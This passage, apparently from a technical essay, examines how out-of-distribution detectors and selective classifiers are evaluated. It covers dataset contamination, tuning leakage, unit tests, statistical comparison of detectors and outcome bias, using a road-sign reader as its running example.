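Labelled German signs are enough to estimate r(x) and the false-alarm rate, but they contain no information about g(x) or the OOD share. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) formalize this limit in *SCOD*. They prove that if a learning algorithm must choose between at least two different detectors, ID examples alone, however many there are, cannot guarantee that it gets as close as one likes to the optimal detector with high probability for all ID and OOD distributions.

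Suppose two detectors disagree about some pictures. The OOD inputs might all be pictures that only the first detector flags, or they might all be pictures that only the second flags. The German training signs are the same in both cases, so the algorithm will make the same choice in both, and in one case that choice will be wrong.

Franc and colleagues call it futile to look for an efficient algorithm that uses only ID data and assumes nothing about the distributions. The theorem is less discouraging in practice because it requires a detector to succeed on every possible OOD distribution. Detectors that use only ID data rely on an assumption, usually that novel inputs have unusual features or produce low confidence. This assumption holds for many datasets, such as the texture photographs, nearly all of which the Mahalanobis score detected. But we can't tell from German signs alone whether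 it holds for Chinese signs.

One way to estimate g(x) is to collect unlabelled pictures from the road, some of which will be OOD. If half of them are, a picture's density in this mixture divided by its density among German signs is 0.5g(x) + 0.5. A kind of picture that is three times as common in the mixture as among German signs then has a g(x) of 5. Franc and colleagues' method, POSCOD, trains a simple classifier on the network's features to tell known ID pictures from the mixture. It estimates the mixture's OOD share at the same time and uses both to calculate g(x).

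POSCOD was tested with an ImageNet classifier and five OOD datasets. The numbers below are areas under a risk curve, in percent, and lower is better. ASH is an existing detector that simplifies the network's internal values before scoring.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| ASH | 19.0 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
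| SIRC with GradNorm | 17.0 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Learned g(x) alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| SIRC with learned g(x) | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| POSCOD | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

Adding r(x) to the learned ratio at least halved the area on every dataset, which strongly supports using both quantities. The comparison with MSP and ASH is less fair, because POSCOD had unlabelled examples from the same OOD dataset it was tested on. Much of SIRC's disadvantage also came from its default settings. When Franc and colleagues tuned both formulas on the test data, with a ratio learned from clean OOD examples, SIRC came much closer to the weighted sum. Its area on SSB-hard was 6.6, compared with 5.9 for the weighted sum, and it did slightly better than the weighted sum on NINCO.

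Narasimhan and colleagues show that a detector trained on unlabelled pictures can lose its advantage over MSP when those pictures contain the wrong kind of OOD input. They trained a detector for a CIFAR-100 classifier with a mixture whose OOD pictures came from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. On photographs of places, its area was 0.182, far better than MSP's 0.338. On house numbers, it was 0.315, slightly worse than MSP's 0.307. When the mixture contained house numbers instead, the area on house numbers fell to 0.221, although only 10% of that mixture was OOD. The residual plug-in, which was not trained on any OOD pictures, did better still, at 0.205.

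The 2024 paper by Franc and colleagues also defines the SCOD risk differently:

SCOD risk = (1 − w) × error rate on passed ID inputs + w × share of OOD inputs passed.

They see it as an advantage that this formula omits the OOD share, which is usually unknown and can change. But the weight w then has to reflect both the share and the relative severity of the two kinds of error, so the carmaker still has to guess the share to choose w. At w = 0.5, the value in their main experiments, detector A has a risk of 0.19 and B of 0.28, even though B lets fewer errors through on the original 10,000 signs. B has the lower risk only if w is below about 0.12.

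### Adding covariate shift

SCOD excludes familiar classes under covariate shift, such as a German stop sign in fog when the training pictures contained no fog. Xia and Bouganis suggest such inputs for later work. Generalized selective classification includes them alongside familiar inputs and novel classes, and counts an answer as an error only if it is wrong.

This changes only the denominator of the density ratio in the optimal rule, which should now include foggy German signs as well as clear ones. Otherwise, a foggy stop sign looks unlike anything in the ID data, the ratio becomes very large and the system always withholds the answer. Including foggy signs keeps the ratio small, so the decision depends on how legible the sign is. The ideal r(x) is the same function for clear and foggy signs because covariate shift doesn't change the relation between a picture and its correct label. However,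 a real network's estimate of r(x) may be poor in fog, since it learned from clear pictures.

Suppose the test also includes 1,000 foggy German signs, and the classifier labels 700 of them correctly. A detector that flags them all stops 300 errors but also withholds 700 correct answers. Flagging them all is better than passing them all on if a wrong sign is ten times as bad as a blank display, but worse if a wrong sign is only twice as bad.

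### A language model as the classifier

Text classifiers also face both novel inputs and classification errors. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to write artificial OOD texts. They then trained smaller models, versions of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, to assign each text to one of the familiar classes or to an extra class for everything else. They studied four uses, including selective classification.

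In one test, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters classified online comments as toxic or harmless, and school mathematics problems served as OOD inputs. At a threshold that passed 95% of the comments, MSP let all the mathematics problems through, while the detector trained on artificial texts let none through. That detector also classified the comments more accurately than the ordinary classifier (93.0% versus 92.0%).

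A harder test required a choice between OOD detection and accuracy. The model judged whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, and the OOD inputs were answers involving other kinds of harm. The new detector let through 56% of them, compared with 90% for MSP, but accuracy on familiar inputs fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. If every lost right answer became a wrong one that reached the user, and that was as bad as letting an OOD input through, the new detector would be better than MSP only if more than about 30% of inputs were OOD. This estimate is rough because the accuracy figures cover all familiar inputs, not just those that pass the detector. Reporting OOD detection and accuracy in separate columns leaves the reader to work out which system is better.

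### What a single number hides

Developers can use a combined score to settle such comparisons, but not to decide what to fix. Detectors A and B have nearly the same selective risk, at 11.5% and 11.0%, but they make different errors. Most of A's errors are misread German signs, so its developers should improve the classifier or its confidence score. Half of B's errors are unknown signs, and adding more German training pictures may not reduce them. A carmaker could also face quite different legal consequences for the two kinds of error.

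Developers can fix this the same way as for F1 and the Matthews coefficient, by publishing the counts of both kinds of error next to the total.

Xia and Bouganis do something similar for rankings. They calculate one AUROC for separating right answers from misclassified ID inputs and another for separating them from OOD inputs. The overall AUROC for any mix is a weighted average of the two. For their ResNet-50, MSP scored 90.4 and 91.0, and energy scored 82.1 and 92.1. Energy would therefore have the better overall AUROC only if more than about 60% of inputs were OOD. With the threshold set to accept 95% of right answers, energy overtook MSP at half that share.

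## How much does the result depend on the test data?

Every score so far depends on knowing which test inputs are OOD. We know this for the sign reader's test because it is invented, but real OOD datasets contain mislabeled inputs, and even a correctly labeled dataset covers only a few of the strange inputs a detector may meet.

### Known classes in the OOD pile

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 "unknown" signs belong to German classes that the classifier knows. A perfect detector flags the other 800 and lets these 200 through. The test counts those 200 correct decisions as misses, so the detector appears to catch only 80% of OOD inputs. Its measured AUROC is about 0.90, because the mislabelled signs outscore other German signs only half the time.

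If a share q of the OOD pile is really ID, then

measured detection rate = (1 − q) × true detection rate + q × alarm rate on the mislabelled inputs.

The second term increases with false alarms, so the worse of two detectors can score higher. With q = 20%, a detector that flags 85% of the truly unknown signs and 5% of the mislabelled ones scores 69%. One that flags 80% and 40% of them, respectively, scores 72%.

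Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found mistakes of this kind in most OOD datasets then in use for ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background. They checked 400 random images from each dataset and excluded the unclear ones. In three datasets, more than half of the remaining images contained a known class.

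Sometimes a whole category overlapped, such as "hayfield" in the Places dataset and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, a known object happened to be in the picture, like the zebra in a photograph labelled "striped". Such pictures penalise good classifiers. In one example, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges behind a flying fox, and this was counted as a miss. An older ResNet-50 misclassified the scene as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so this was counted as a detection.

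When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, the vision transformer's miss rates fell sharply. On the Species dataset, the miss rate fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score, which shifted the comparison 7.6 points in favour of Mahalanobis.

A newer experiment suggests that the effect of contamination is not quite as simple as in the example of the perfect detector. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a much stronger classifier, on the same eleven datasets. The last column below gives the ID-positive FPR95 of the best detector. All values are percentages.

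| OOD dataset | Images with a known class | Let through by the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 25.3 |
| Species | 57.0 | 40.2 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 30.0 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 33.1 |
| COOD | 38.2 | 13.8 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1 | 48.2 |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9 | 11.9 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 |

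A detector that is perfect by Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition would let through nearly all the images counted in the middle column. On six of the datasets, the best real detector let through clearly fewer, so it must have flagged many images that contain a known object. On Places, it flagged at least 57% of them. Flagging a street scene with a familiar kind of pole at the edge is not obviously a mistake, since the classifier gives only one label per picture. Readers therefore can't correct a published score by subtracting the contaminated share, because the test has to be rerun without those images.

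Rozumnyi and colleagues did this with the images that had passed the 2023 check, and the best detector let through 12.2% of them. Averaging the best detector's rate on each full dataset, in the same proportions, gives about 20%, even though the best detector could differ between datasets.

The in-distribution set has errors too. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had been unable to assign to a class, and identified an object from outside the 1,000 classes in 655 of them. Those 655 are only 1.3% of the 50,000 validation images, but a 5% false-alarm rate allows just 2,500 alarms on the whole set, and a perfect detector would use 655 of those on images it was right to flag.

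### NINCO and its unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to replace the contaminated datasets. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and discarded any that showed, or might have shown, even part of an object from an ImageNet class.

Separate results for each of the 64 classes show where a detector fails. The best combination on average, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often classified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which they classified as bagels. The pictures contain enough information to distinguish the seals from sea lions, because a network trained on a longer list of classes identified 92% of the seals correctly.

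NINCO comes with 17 "unit tests", each consisting of 400 synthetic images that any detector should catch, such as plain black ones. A detector fails a unit test if it misses more than 10% of the images. For nearly every classifier, the detector that did best on NINCO used the network's features. But three such detectors, Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM, each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. With one ConvNeXt network, Mahalanobis missed every black, white and grey image, while MSP caught them all. A carmaker that chose its detector by NINCO alone could end up with one that raises no alarm when mud covers the camera.

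### Tuning on the test's own kind of novelty

Contamination usually makes a detector look worse than it is, but tuning the detector on examples from the same source as the OOD test images can make it look better than it is.

In 2018, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* proposed a protocol with three datasets instead of two:

1. Train the classifier on the ID dataset.
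2. Choose the threshold and other settings with a second dataset as the OOD examples.
3. Measure accuracy on new ID inputs and an equal number of inputs from a third dataset.

Each method was tested on 308 such trios of datasets. Accuracy fell most for a network trained directly to separate the first dataset from the second. It was almost perfect on new images from those two but only 68% accurate on the third, where guessing would give 50%. On the more complex images, the methods' average accuracy ranged from 60% to 78%, and ODIN's was the highest.

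Those numbers are dated, as the largest images were 96 pixels wide and the classifiers were a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50. Accuracy at a fixed threshold also penalises a detector that ranks the third dataset well but has a poorly chosen threshold.

In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) avoided the threshold problem by using AUROC and found a similar fall with newer classifiers. They first fitted each detector on half the images of one OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. They then fitted it on all the other OOD datasets and tested it on the same test images. The table gives average AUROCs in percent.

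| What they fitted | ImageNet, same source | ImageNet, other sources | CIFAR-100, same source | CIFAR-100, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Weights for 13 summary numbers | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Weights for all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, fitting all the features seemed to add almost ten points, but only a quarter of that gain remained when the OOD images came from a new source. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on a new source than a score that required no fitting. Testing on held-out images from the same dataset doesn't reveal this problem, because a detector that has only learned to recognise that dataset will also recognise the held-out images.

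There is a simple geometric explanation for detectors that use a weighted sum of features. Draw an arrow from the average ID input to the average input of the OOD dataset in the test, and measure its length L in standard deviations. A detector fitted on that dataset looks along the arrow and separates the two groups by L. A detector fitted on other datasets looks along their average arrow, at an angle θ to the first, and separates the groups by only L cos θ. The loss is therefore

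L(1 − cos θ).

If L is 2 and both groups form bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is 0.92 when the arrows coincide, 0.90 when cos θ is 0.9 and 0.71 when it is 0.4. Lee and Kang measured average cosines of about 0.91 for summary numbers that don't show which known class a picture resembles, and 0.42 for detector inputs that do. A detector given the classes in a fixed order can learn that one dataset's pictures lie close to "speed limit 30", but this doesn't help it with a dataset whose pictures lie close to "stop".

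Tuning on OOD data is not always harmful. Lee and Kang found no inflation when they chose one constant on the validation dataset that the benchmark provides for tuning. The gap for the larger fits also shrank as they added OOD datasets, and it was still shrinking when they had no more to add. The poor results for CIFAR-100 therefore apply to detectors fitted on five other datasets, and detectors fitted on a much more varied collection might do better.

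### Near, far and farther

Many of the 2026 comparisons use OpenOOD, a collection of datasets and code that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) enlarged in *OpenOOD v1.5*. It divides OOD datasets into near and far, where near-OOD inputs are closer to the ID classes in meaning or appearance (Genç, 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). For an ImageNet classifier, SSB-hard and NINCO are near, while iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far. For the sign reader, a Chinese sign would be near and a photograph of a cow would be far.

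Good results on far datasets are weak evidence of good results on near ones. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, a detector described in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 0.01% of handwritten digits but 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures. With ImageNet as the ID data, it missed 18% of Textures and 61% of NINCO.

A far dataset can be harder than a near one. With EVA02-L, the best detector let through 21.2% of Textures, a far dataset, and 16.9% of NINCO, a near one. Contamination is a likely reason, since a quarter of Textures contains known classes and NINCO should contain none. An even larger share of SSB-hard, the other near dataset for ImageNet, contains known classes, which makes the near group look harder than it is.

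Novel inputs also differ in ways other than distance. Azeem and colleagues ran 19 detectors on a network trained on handwritten digits. GradNorm had the best AUROC for digits with added noise (89%) but an AUROC of 0% for digits with inverted colours, so it ranked every inverted digit as more familiar than every normal one. Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 66% for the noisy digits and 100% for the inverted ones.

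Some of the other low values in that comparison may come from programming errors. Energy is a smoothed version of the largest logit, so the two scores should have similar AUROCs. Instead, the two AUROCs add up to exactly 100% for all five kinds of novelty shown, as they would if the tool had reversed the sign of one score. A sign error wouldn't explain GradNorm's inconsistency, because reversing its sign would only swap the kinds of novelty it detects with those it doesn't.

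Changing the ID data can have as large an effect. *SABRE* (2026) reports that MCM, a detector that compares pictures with the names of known classes, scored 97.7 when the OOD inputs came from iNaturalist. On tissue slides it scored 31.2, well below chance, while Mahalanobis still performed well. The same pattern appeared with all five networks tested.

#### When the system ignores the object

If the car's software overlooks a Chinese sign entirely, the novelty detector never receives a picture to score.

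*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual test for object detection leaves out unknown objects that the model overlooks, because it computes AUROC and FPR95 only from the objects the model reports. One model trained on driving scenes reported no objects in 59% of the images in an OOD dataset. If a system overlooks 60 of 100 unknown objects and flags 38 of the other 40, its detection rate appears to be 95%, although it has flagged only 38% of the unknown objects.

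Montoya and colleagues also found known classes in the OOD images, especially people and dining tables. They removed these images by hand and sorted the rest into near, far and farther sets. They also added measures that use the labelled positions of the unknown objects, including the share of these objects that the system recognises as unknown and the share it mistakes for a known class.

Models found near objects more easily than far ones but mistook them for known classes more often. They mostly missed the far objects, so a test that counts only objects mistaken for known classes makes far objects look easier than they are. The "farther" results are harder to interpret because the training data changed along with the distance. The models tested on that set were trained on driving scenes, while those tested on the other two sets were trained on a general photograph collection.

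### The classifier varies too

A detector's score also depends on the classifier it is paired with. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund studied the effect of wrong labels in the classifier's training data. They trained 396 classifiers of three designs, using several sets of labels and three random seeds, and tested 20 detectors on each.

With correct CIFAR-10 labels, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 96.1%. With labels from human annotators, the AUROC was 87.9% when 9% of the labels were wrong, rose to 92.4% at 17%, and fell to 86.7% at 40%. On photographs of clothing, it was higher with 38% wrong labels than with correct ones. This irregularity is a reason to train several classifiers before attributing a difference of a few points to the detector.

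One cause of the decline is that most detectors can hardly tell misclassified ID inputs from OOD inputs. The overall AUROC is an average of two others, weighted by the classifier's accuracy:

AUROC = accuracy × AUROC for correct ID inputs + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC for misclassified ID inputs.

If a detector separates OOD inputs from correctly classified in-distribution inputs with an AUROC of 0.95, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.50, its overall AUROC is 0.93 when the classifier is 95% accurate and 0.82 when it is 70% accurate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat the confusion between OOD and misclassified inputs as an important limitation. In selective classification with OOD data (SCOD), much of the drop in AUROC is harmless because the gate should withhold the classifier's output for both.

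### Cross-validation for OOD tests

Results also depend on how researchers split their data. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which divides a dataset into several parts, tests on each in turn and averages the results. But ordinary cross-validation on OOD data would put some pictures of an unknown class in the tuning data and others in the test data, so the class would no longer be unknown during testing.

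Urrea-Castaño and colleagues therefore spread each ID class evenly over the parts but keep all the pictures of an OOD class in the same part. If the sign reader's developers had 50 classes of foreign sign, they could tune with 40, test on the other 10, and rotate until every class had been in the test set once.

To check the method, they first compared detectors in a large number of experiments and noted which differences were statistically significant. Their cross-validation reproduced these findings with an agreement score of up to 9.86 out of 10. This shows that the method gives stable results with fewer experiments, but not that the results apply to OOD data from other sources. Classes from one dataset can share a camera, a resolution and a style, and Lee and Kang's results suggest that a flexible detector will rely on whatever its tuning data share with the test data. Developers who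 have OOD images from several sources should keep all images from a source on the same side of each split, as they do for each class.

### Where the detectors stand in 2026

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives OpenOOD results for Swin-T, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The table shows six of the twelve detectors in the paper, including VNS, which the paper proposes. The values are ID-positive FPR95s in percent, so lower is better. The last column is the standard deviation across the five datasets.

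| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.9 | 61.2 | 37.3 | 60.9 | 49.3 | 57.9 | 16.2 |
| GEN | 79.2 | 48.0 | 20.5 | 44.6 | 32.7 | 45.0 | 22.0 |
| KNN | 87.4 | 59.3 | 31.9 | 39.7 | 39.6 | 51.6 | 22.5 |
| RMDS++ | 84.1 | 51.1 | 12.1 | 40.7 | 29.6 | 43.5 | 26.9 |
| VNS | 70.0 | 41.9 | 15.2 | 42.9 | 25.7 | 39.2 | 20.8 |
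| ASH | 95.7 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 96.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 1.0 |

GEN uses the softmax probabilities, and RMDS++ is relative Mahalanobis on features scaled to equal length. ASH did worse than chance here, although it beat MSP on all three far datasets in Franc and colleagues' tests. A detector's leaderboard rank therefore holds only for the classifier used in that leaderboard.

The hardest benchmark of 2026 is Fi-ImageNet-1k, a set of 655 images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found among ImageNet's validation images. Human annotators had once accepted each of them as a known class. They come from the same collection as the in-distribution images, so a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. With the best of 21 detectors, the eight ordinary classifiers let through 64% to 80% of these images. Earlier labelling mistakes determined which images were included, so these figures describe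 look-alikes rather than novel inputs in general.

Models that match pictures with text did better when they were also given names for things outside the known classes. The best result came from SigLIP2-g, which let through 51% of unknown objects when it used a language model's suggestions for close relatives of each known class. When it was given the correct names of the unknown objects, it let through only 6%. No real detector has a list of those names, but a carmaker could compile part of one by naming the foreign road signs its cars are likely to encounter.

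In the 2026 rankings, no detector leads on every dataset. Three methods lead on the five datasets in the Swin-T results, and with EVA02-L, seven detectors were each best on at least one of 15 datasets. The rankings also support Mahalanobis scores on features scaled to equal length as strong candidates for large classifiers. These scores were the best choice on Fi-ImageNet-1k for six of the eight classifiers and came second to VNS on Swin-T. Lee and Kang's variant improved on the ordinary version for 16 of 17 classifiers. Anyone who adopts such a score should still run the unit tests, because older Mahalanobis scores did poorly on black images.

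### Reporting several OOD datasets

With Swin-T, RMDS++ has a better average than GEN, but GEN misses fewer images on the hardest dataset. A developer who expects mostly images very unlike the training data would prefer RMDS++, and one who expects images that resemble it would prefer GEN. Readers can make that choice only if the paper reports each dataset's results separately.

An evaluation should report the worst result across datasets alongside the average, because a safety requirement usually has to hold for every kind of novelty the developers have foreseen. But the worst result is only useful if the datasets are clean. SSB-hard gives the worst result for five of the six detectors above, and about two fifths of its images contain known classes. Adding datasets can't improve the worst result and may make it worse, so it is comparable only between detectors tested on the same datasets.

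An average should come with its spread. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), the GRAM detector missed 36% of near-OOD inputs on average, with a spread of 24 points, but missed none of the most extreme ones. A small spread doesn't necessarily mean a detector is good, since ASH failed almost equally on all five datasets. The author should also explain how they weighted the average. Lee and Kang found that averaging within the near and far groups first, instead of giving every dataset equal weight, changed CIFAR-100 results by more than one AUROC point.

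Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing results for every OOD class and leaving the unit tests out of the average. If a detector missed every black image but caught everything in the other 16 unit tests, its average miss rate over the 17 would be 6%. They instead report the number of unit tests a detector fails, which should be zero for a good detector.

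## What can individual cases show about a detector?

People also judge detectors by single cases, such as a video of a display going blank in front of an ordinary German stop sign. This is normal behaviour for detector A, whose threshold produces false alarms on 5% of German signs. If these occur independently, a driver who passes 60 such signs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one false alarm.

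*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the detector's task as a hypothesis test on a single sample. The null hypothesis is that the input comes from the training distribution, and the detector rejects that hypothesis when a score crosses a fixed threshold. Even a well-built test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time.

A detector's response to a single unknown sign is weak evidence of how good the detector is. Suppose a car is equally likely to contain detector A, which catches 70% of unknown signs, or detector B, which catches 50%. If the car flags one unknown sign, the probability that it contains A rises from 50% to 58%, and if it misses the sign, the probability falls to 38%.

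### Is this one input out of distribution?

The question of whether a single input is out-of-distribution (OOD) may have no answer, because a distribution describes how often inputs occur, not what one input is like. Zhang and colleagues define OOD as a relation between two distributions. A photograph of a faded German sign is OOD relative to a collection of new signs but in-distribution relative to a collection of signs of all ages.

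Even when both distributions are known, it may be impossible to tell which one an input came from. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give an example in which ID inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centered at 0 and OOD inputs are drawn from a much narrower one with the same center. If the narrow curve is a tenth as wide, the density at 0 is ten times as high for OOD inputs as for ID inputs. An input of 0 then has a 53% chance of being OOD if 10% of all inputs are OOD, but only a 9% chance if 1% are. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when the two distributions overlap like this.

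Defining OOD inputs as those with low density under the training distribution would turn the task into what Zhang and Wischik call outlier detection. They treat it as a different task, since the OOD numbers in their example are not outliers. Density can also mislead when an input consists of many numbers, such as a picture. If 1,000 numbers are drawn independently from a standard bell curve, their joint density is highest where all of them are 0, but nearly every sample lies about 32 units from that point. An input at that point would have the highest possible density but look like none of the samples.

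D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, conclude that OOD has no universal mathematical definition. They consider a criterion based on the region where samples typically fall, but object that it would apply to sets of inputs rather than to single points.

Guérin and colleagues discuss another definition that can't be used to tell whether an individual picture is OOD. It counts a set of pictures as OOD if the classifier's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of 75%, their set of CIFAR-10 pictures would be ID when brightened by a factor of 2 and OOD when brightened by a factor of 3.

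Novel classes are the main exception. Here "OOD" means outside the classifier's list of classes, so a dinosaur is OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier and a Chinese sign is OOD for the German sign reader. Anyone who can identify the object can tell from one picture whether it is OOD.

### A reasonable alarm can withhold a right answer

Whether an alarm was reasonable is a separate question from whether the classifier was right. Suppose a system reads 100 worn signs, each with a 30% chance of being misread, and a blank display does 1 unit of harm while a wrong one does 10. Withholding all 100 answers does 100 units of harm, and showing them all does about 300. The system should therefore withhold every answer, although about 70 would have been right. Someone who knew only the outcomes would think those 70 alarms were mistakes.

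Psychologists call this way of judging outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

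The students saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, therefore showed each of 692 people only one version. The gap grew. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even participants who said outcomes should not count showed the bias. But most apparently thought outcomes should count, so the gap partly reflects a rule people endorse and not just a lapse. Both experiments were about human decisions, and the bias may be stronger or weaker when people judge a detector.

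Individual outcomes can be informative when a detector's error rates aren't already known. Baron and Hershey compare outcomes to cards drawn from a deck. Drawing cards helps someone estimate the proportion of red ones only if they don't already know it. Similarly, a carmaker with no test results learns a little about a detector's error rates from one sign, while a carmaker that has tested the detector on 10,000 signs learns almost nothing from one more of the same kind.

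### Comparing two detectors on the same inputs

If detectors A and B fail independently, A alone catches a given unknown sign with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, and B alone with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. In the remaining 50% of cases, both catch it or both miss it, so the result doesn't distinguish them. When only one detector catches the sign, there is a 30% chance that it is B, even though B is worse at detecting unknown signs.

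With 100 unknown signs, A should win about 35 to 15. McNemar's test checks whether such a lead could easily be chance. It ignores the inputs on which the detectors agree and calculates

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b),

where a is the number of inputs that only A gets right and b the number that only B gets right. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here χ² is 20²/50 = 8, with a p-value of about 0.005, so if the detectors were equally good, a lead this large in either direction would occur about once in 200 tests.

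With only 20 signs, the expected score would be 7 to 3 and χ² would be 1.6, far from significant. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses the test to compare text classifiers. When two classifiers differ on fewer than 20 inputs, it replaces the formula with the mid-p version of the test, which uses binomial probabilities and counts the observed score at half its probability. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and recommended mid-p over the usual exact test, which is too cautious. For a score of 7 to 3, the p-value is 0.23 with mid-p and 0.34 with the exact test.

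Independence is a convenient assumption, but two detectors that use the same network will often miss the same signs. Detection rates of 70% and 50% on 100 signs are compatible with quite different results:

| Overlap between the detectors | Only A detects | Only B detects | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B catches only signs that A also catches | 20 | 0 | 20 | below 0.001 |
| Independent | 35 | 15 | 8 | 0.005 |
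| As little overlap as possible | 50 | 30 | 5 | 0.025 |

Readers therefore can't run McNemar's test from two published detection rates. They need to know how both detectors did on each input.

The same test applies to the classifier's errors. On the original 10,000 signs, B stopped 905 wrong answers and A stopped 880. If the detectors' alarms are independent within the unknown signs and within the misread German ones, B alone stopped about 474 errors and A alone about 449. That gives a χ² of 0.7, so B's lead of 25 errors could easily be chance.

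### What a perfect record proves

A detector that flags 20 out of 20 unknown signs may still miss a good many. If its true detection rate is d, it flags all of n independent signs with probability dⁿ. The lowest rate that one can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one at which a perfect record has a 5% chance:

d = 0.05^(1/n).

| Unknown signs, all flagged | Detection rate established with 95% confidence |
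|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 300 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

After n detections without a miss, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 3/n. With 300 cases, a single miss reduces the lower bound on the detection rate from about 99% to 98.4%.

These bounds assume that the signs are independent random draws from the population of interest. Three hundred video frames of one Chinese sign are closer to one test than to 300, and tests on 300 different Chinese signs provide no bound for Japanese ones. The bounds also assume that the number of signs was fixed in advance, because a demonstrator who can stop just before the first miss can present a perfect record for almost any detector.

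### How cases come to attention

An author could fill a figure with 20 real examples of detector A's successes or 20 of its misses. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a paper on methods for explaining neural networks, warns that inspecting a few examples can lead researchers to cherry-pick without intending to, because they tend to see evidence for what they already believe.

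Hand-picking whole datasets can mislead in the same way. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of datasets for classifying measurements over time, demonstrates this deliberately. The paper makes a method with little merit look very good by reporting results on only 20 hand-picked datasets.

Readers can rarely detect such a choice afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies examples that show how an input would have to change to get a different answer. It found that cherry-picked examples can look like ordinary variation, even to someone who can rerun the stated procedure, and it recommends setting selection rules beforehand. For a figure about a detector, the rule could be to show the first 20 OOD inputs in the test file.

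Harm also affects which cases get examined. If one in a hundred missed signs leads to an accident, detector A's 300 misses produce about three accidents. Every accident from an unknown sign in the carmaker's files will involve a miss, but the same would be true of a detector that caught 99% of unknown signs. Only the number of accidents relative to the number of unknown signs that cars passed is evidence of the detection rate. Baron and Hershey make a similar point about policy, where a decision that turns out well seldom leads to an inquiry.

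Selection is less visible when the alarm determines which answers someone checks. In medicine this is called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result exceeds a threshold, so they learn little about cancers in the others. Machine-learning researchers call the same problem "selective labels", as in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

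Suppose reviewers check all 1,150 of detector A's alarms but only 100 of its 8,850 non-alarms, which they check because drivers complained about them. Of these 100, 30 are unknown signs. Among the checked signs, the detection rate is 700/730, or 96%, compared with a true rate of 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 450/520, or 87%, compared with a true rate of 5%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes errors in the same two directions when doctors verify only positive results.

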